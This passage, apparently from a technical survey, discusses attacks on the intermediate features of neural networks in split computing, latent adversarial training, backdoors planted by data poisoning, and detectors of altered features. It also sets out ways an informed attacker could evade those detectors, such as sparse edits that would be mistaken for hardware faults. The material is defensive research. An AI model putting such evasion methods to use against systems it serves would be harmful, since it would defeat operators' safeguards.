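| All features of a layer, slightly | The link between two devices | Invisible in the picture, and an outlier test may miss it | A limit on size, with no natural scale | Untargeted only: compressed layers resist several attacks, but not PGD (Zhang and colleagues) |
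| A few pooled features | The stored or transmitted features | Invisible in the picture | Floor at zero, and limits on the number and size of changes | Targeted: exact solutions for linear heads and a few examples, but no measured success curve |
| Random noise in all layers | Every layer of the running network | Invisible in the picture | None on direction or size | Untargeted: large noise reveals a backdoor's target class but cannot reach a freely chosen one (Ren and colleagues) |
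| Activations of a language model | The vectors of some input tokens | Invisible in the text | Number of dimensions, with no limit on size | Targeted: exact strings of up to hundreds of tokens (Fort), not tested on image features |

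## Hardening later layers and detecting altered features

Adversarial training is the standard defence against pixel attacks, but it protects less well against changes to intermediate features. Kumari and colleagues tested networks trained on PGD-altered images from five datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to a nine-class version of ImageNet. They ran PGD directly on the features at layers spread evenly through each network. Accuracy was lower under these attacks than under pixel attacks. It generally fell with depth, then recovered somewhat over the last few layers. The deepest layer they attacked comes just before the logits, where pooled features would be.

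### How much of the weakness comes from the budget

The budget makes part of this result unsurprising. Kumari and colleagues based each layer's limit on how far pixel attacks move its features, measured by the L∞ norm, which records only the largest single change. If a pixel attack moves one of 512 features by 0.5 and the others by 0.05, a feature attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can move all 512 by 0.5. The total change is then almost ten times as large, and may include combinations of feature values that no image can produce. An attacker with this much freedom should usually do better than the pixel attack used to set the budget.

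Adversarial training may also leave the later layers weak. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network is split into a first part and a head, its constant is at most the product of their constants. For example, if the first part has a constant of 0.1 and the head has a constant of 20, a pixel change can move the output by at most twice its own size, but a direct feature change might move it by 20 times its size. Training on altered pixels favors a small product, which a network can achieve by shrinking changes in the first part while the head's constant stays large.

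The measurements fit this explanation. Near the test images, the adversarially trained networks had lower constants than ordinary networks overall, but their later parts showed no such pattern. (The constants of the parts are hard to compare between networks, because rescaling the features changes both constants and leaves the product alone. The attack results do not have this problem, since the budget grows with the features.)

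These results are compatible with the finding of Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia that features are harder to attack than pixels. They attacked undefended networks, where pixel attacks succeed so often that feature attacks can hardly do better. Roth and colleagues, for example, cut an undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 2.6% by changing each colour value by at most 8/255. An adversarially trained version kept 55.2%, so a feature attack could lower its accuracy much further. Zhang and colleagues also set the same nominal limit on changes to pixels and features, whereas Kumari and colleagues fitted the limit to each layer.

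### Training against feature changes

Kumari and colleagues used the weakness to improve the networks. Their latent adversarial training starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. Run PGD on the pixels and compute the loss on the altered images.
2. Compute the features of the original images at a chosen layer, and set the feature budget from how far pixel attacks move the features there.
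3. Run PGD on those features within the budget and compute the loss again.
4. Take a weighted average of the two losses and update the network's weights.

On CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.2 for the pixel loss and 0.8 for the feature loss gave the best results. One to five passes over the training images were enough. The table compares the results with those from the same amount of further training on altered pixels alone. All attacks in the table change pixels, by at most 8/255 per colour value (0.3 of the brightness range for the digits).

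| Images | Accuracy under attack, pixel training | Accuracy under attack, latent training | Clean accuracy, pixel / latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 87.27% / 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 60.38% / 60.94% |
| House numbers | 54.58% | 60.23% | 91.88% / 91.65% |
| Nine-class ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 91.83% / 89.86% |
| Handwritten digits | 93.75% | 94.21% | 98.40% / 98.38% |

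The gains are moderate, and clean accuracy on the ImageNet images fell by two points. The gains seem to come from searching for harmful changes, because adding Gaussian noise to the same layer gave 46.99% on CIFAR-10, no better than pixel training. Replacing PGD on the features with a single gradient step gave only 48.83%. The table shows the best layer for each set of images, which favours the method. But choosing one of four layers at random at every step gave 53.50% on CIFAR-10, so the exact layer may not matter much there.

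Resistance to feature changes also improved at most of the inner layers, but the main results concern pixels. Kumari and colleagues searched for pixel changes that reproduce a harmful feature change, but this gained little over PGD. The attack lowered accuracy on digits to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for PGD, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the two attacks were within 0.2 points of each other. Deeper layers were generally easier to attack directly, but the pixel attack worked best when it targeted the first or second of the tested layers, probably because changes at deeper layers are harder to reproduce in an image.

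In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 while adversarially altering its activations after the last residual block, just before average pooling. They wanted the network to withstand failures that its developers had not anticipated, rather than attackers who can reach the features. They reasoned that such failures might be easier to provoke by altering activations than to find by searching through images.

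Casper and colleagues first planted eight trojans (also called backdoors) in a network by poisoning its ImageNet training data. Four responded to a 64×64-pixel patch and four to something that occurs naturally in some photographs. They then trained the network for one pass over clean images, using pixel attacks, feature attacks or random feature changes. They measured its accuracy on clean images, images altered by 18 kinds of attack not used in training, and images containing the triggers.

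For each method, the balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on the size of the training attack and when training stops. The comparison therefore used Pareto frontiers, which contain the saved versions of the network that no other version beats on both clean and robust accuracy. Every frontier consisted entirely of networks trained with feature attacks. Compared with pixel attacks, feature attacks improved the area under the frontier by 68% more for the 18 unfamiliar attacks, 68% more for the patch trojans and 1.5% more for the natural trojans. These percentages compare areas, not the share of attacks that training stopped. Most networks trained on pixel attacks became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

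The comparison may somewhat favour feature attacks. Casper and colleagues ran them with two distance measures and pooled the results, which probably gave the method more chances to place a network on the frontier. They also chose the layer by trying several, and say the method is less predictable than pixel training and takes more effort to configure.

For a linear head with two classes, the formulas for the smallest edit imply that the worst feature change of size ε reduces the margin by ε times the dual norm of d. In the earlier example, the margin is 3 and d = (−2, 1, 2, 0), so a budget of 0.5 leaves a margin of 1.5 under the L2 norm, 0.5 under L∞ and 2 under L1. Training against L1 changes would therefore shrink the largest absolute entry of d, which would limit how much a change to any single channel could reduce the margin. Neither study trained or tested a network on sparse feature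 changes, and a network that resists small changes to every feature may still misclassify an input after a large change to one.

A network can also withstand a fixed budget just by scaling up its features. If it doubles them all and keeps the head's weights, the margin rises from 3 to 6, but the worst L2 change of size 0.5 still removes only 1.5. Kumari and colleagues' rule prevents this by recalculating the budget during training. Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between ordinary and normalised distances, but they also say that the size of a feature change is hard to interpret or to choose on principle.

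Both studies predate 2025, and their image results rest on a handful of convolutional classifiers.

### Where an attacker could reach the features

Split computing, also called split inference or collaborative inference, reduces computation on the device, but the intermediate features may cross a wireless link or pass through other machines on their way to the server. Someone who controls part of that route could alter the features without changing the photograph.

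Split learning divides the training of a network in a similar way. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) describes threats that include reconstructing private images and planting backdoors. A backdoor stays in the weights, whereas an altered feature vector in split inference affects one prediction.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies an attacker who can intercept and replace the intermediate features but does not know the network. The attacker learns from past traffic what normal features look like and sends altered ones that resemble them. The attack is untargeted, since any confident wrong answer counts as a success, and it changes whole feature maps.

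Much of this attack's reported success seems to come from poor reconstruction. The attacker passes the features through an autoencoder, and a strength setting controls how far they then move from the original. At strength zero, where the autoencoder only tries to reproduce the features, the reported success rate was already 83.33% for AlexNet cut at its third layer and 97.12% for MobileNet cut at layer 20.

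### A detector that allows for noise

Yousefi and Debroy's detector also uses a variational autoencoder, but runs it on the server. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal features during a period they assume is free of attacks. For each new set of features, the detector computes the reconstruction error and how far the compressed code lies from its normal range. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples only, then uses these two measurements to flag suspicious features.

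Noise on the link makes detection harder. In one test with VGG-19, a simpler detector with the same autoencoder raised false alarms on 0.4% of normal features without noise and on 30.1% with it. The classifier itself is much less sensitive to noise, losing 0.57 points of accuracy under "severe" noise and 8.29 under "extreme" noise.

The noise comes in bursts that change a few values a lot. Because the reconstruction error sums squared differences, a single burst can dominate it. Yousefi and Debroy therefore add two measures that bursts have little effect on: the median difference between the original and rebuilt values, and the typical deviation from that median. These measures stay reliable unless more than half of the values are corrupt.

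The table shows the AUROC for a strong attack, with strength 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Network and cut | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, layer 20 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.465 |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.705 |
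| AlexNet, layer 10 | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.527 |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.619 |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.914 |

At earlier cuts in VGG-19, the AUROC under severe noise was at least 0.994. Yousefi and Debroy conclude that attacks at deeper layers are harder to detect because the altered features look more like normal ones. But MobileNet does not follow that pattern, and the VGG-19 results at layer 20 are erratic. Under severe noise, the AUROC at that layer fell from 0.853 to 0.555 as attack strength rose from 0.6 to 0.8, although a stronger attack should be easier to detect.

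A sparse edit could be especially hard for this detector to catch. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds each of 512 features with an error of 0.1, and an attacker raises three of them by 4. If the autoencoder does not reproduce the increases, the sum of squared errors rises from about 5 to 56, but the median error stays at 0.1. A burst of noise also raises the sum while leaving the median almost unchanged. In the moderate setting, noise corrupts each value of an affected example with 1% probability, or about five values in 512, so an edit to three features changes fewer values than the noise typically does. A detector that has learned to accept such bursts may accept the edit too, unless the changes are much larger than the noise. The reported results do not test this, because the attack came from an autoencoder and may have left traces that a direct edit would lack.

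### Telling attacks from hardware faults

A faulty processor can also corrupt features. The operator should test or repair the device after a fault, but reject the image after an attack. In *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to distinguish clean, faulty and attacked features. They used a ResNet-50 that compresses its features to between 1 and 12 channels before sending them.

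Esposito and colleagues simulated faults by flipping bits in blocks of the device's calculations. In their attacks, the attacker knew the device's part of the network, could query the server's part, and changed the image's pixels until the prediction changed. They assumed that the link between the device and the server was intact, so the attacks altered the features the server received only by changing the pixels.

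The two kinds of corruption looked different. With three channels, the standard deviation of the normalised values was 0.70 for clean features, 0.74 for attacked ones and 0.11 for faulty ones. Attacks thus changed the overall distribution only slightly, while faults changed it drastically. The detector rarely confused the two, and most of its errors were between clean and attacked features:

| Channels sent | Clean features recognised | Faults recognised | Attacks recognised | Extra computation |
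|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.34% | 96.28% | 86.94% | 26.59% |
| 3 | 95.58% | 96.69% | 97.96% | 31.07% |
| 9 | 99.60% | 95.04% | 95.92% | 34.32% |

Esposito and colleagues prefer three channels as a compromise between accuracy and computation. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, of 97.84%, but the score calculated from their table of errors is nearer 96.8%. False alarms would be a bigger problem in use than this score suggests. The detector labels 4.42% of clean features as attacked, so if one image in 1,000 is an attack, it would raise about 45 false alarms for every attack it catches.

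The test may also be easier than real use. The clean, faulty and attacked examples all come from the same 2,500 photographs, with two attacked versions of each. If the examples were split at random into training and test sets, as appears to be the case, the training set contained other versions of many of the test photographs.

Neither of the corrupted classes in this experiment includes direct sparse edits. Such an edit is deliberate, but like some faults it changes a few values sharply and leaves the rest unchanged. The attack examples used to train the detector came from altered photographs, which shift many features at once, so the detector might well label a sparse edit as a fault. The operator would then send the device for repair while the attacker still had access to the link.

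### What message authentication can prevent

Cryptography is a more direct defence against changes on the link. The device and the server share a secret key, which the device uses to compute a short tag from the features. The server recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance of producing a valid tag for altered features, however small or sparse the change. If each message also carries a number that is never reused, the attacker cannot replay an old message either.

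A 32-byte tag for detecting changes adds about 3% to a vector of 512 features at 16 bits each, which takes up 1,024 bytes. Yousefi and Debroy rule out homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, which let machines compute on hidden data, as too demanding for small devices. Checking that a message has not changed requires far less computation than those methods.

Authentication requires every bit to arrive intact, because it rejects accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. This is usually acceptable, since ordinary digital links correct errors or resend damaged packets. But authentication would not suit a system that saves time by accepting slightly corrupted features, the kind the noise-aware detector is meant for.

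A valid tag shows only that the features are the ones the device sent. The attacks of Esposito and colleagues would pass the check, because the device computes its features correctly from an altered photograph and then signs them. The check would also miss a hardware fault that occurs before the device computes the tag, an edit by someone who has taken over the device and its key, and a change to the features in the server's memory after the check. Detectors remain useful in these cases.

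### Adding noise to reveal an attack

The detector of Roth and colleagues runs many noisy copies of an image through the network and measures how the logit of every other class changes relative to that of the predicted class. The predicted class should keep most of its lead on a normal image, but on an altered image the noise tends to undo part of the attack, so the logit of the true class rises.

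Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. Roth and colleagues therefore standardise the change for each pair using training images, and set thresholds that allow about 1% false alarms. The test flags an image if any class exceeds its threshold, and takes the class that exceeds it by the most as a guess at the true class.

The test worked very well against ordinary PGD attacks. For the largest of three CIFAR-10 networks, it flagged 99.1% of the attacked images and 0.2% of the clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, it flagged at least 99.6% of the attacked images and at most 1.9% of the clean ones. A second classifier trained on the noise responses restored accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images to 92.7%.

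Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and looked for pixel changes that worked on average over 100 noisy copies. Detection rates on the three CIFAR-10 networks fell to between 71.4% and 81.3%, with false alarms on 2.8% to 4.5% of clean images. They considered these detection rates remarkably high and concluded that even an attacker aware of the defence could not evade it.

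Others soon challenged that conclusion. *Are Odds Really Odd? Bypassing Statistical Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) appeared within months as a reply to the test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a later evaluation in which attackers who knew the test exposed its flaws by running PGD with a loss designed for it. Those attackers attributed the failure to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. The 71.4% is therefore better read as the detection rate against one informed attack than as a lower limit.

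Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the defences' designers had tried to test them against informed attackers. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and each attack had to be tuned to its defence. These results are also a reason for caution about the two detectors from 2026. Yousefi and Debroy assume that the attacker neither knows the detector nor can query it. Esposito and colleagues describe their attacks as optimised to make the features resemble clean ones, but the attack procedure never uses the detector.

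Noise in the image would probably not reveal a direct feature edit at all. Suppose an attacker adds the same δ to the pooled features of every noisy copy, and a linear head follows. The feature change caused by noise η is then

(φ(x + η) + δ) − (φ(x) + δ) = φ(x + η) − φ(x),

which does not depend on δ. The true class has no reason to regain its lead, because noise in the pixels cannot undo a change made after them. Adding noise to the features instead would be no better, since a linear head responds to that noise in the same way whatever the features are.

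Testing the features can detect an edit, but an attacker who knows the test can choose an edit that passes it. If the server rejects features when any channel exceeds its highest value on real images, the attacker can add that ceiling to the linear programme as a constraint. In the three-class example, the ceiling would not affect the smallest edit, which lowers feature 1 from 2 to 0.5. Checking which values occur together would restrict the attacker more, because a channel's value can be normal on its own but unusual given the values of the other channels.
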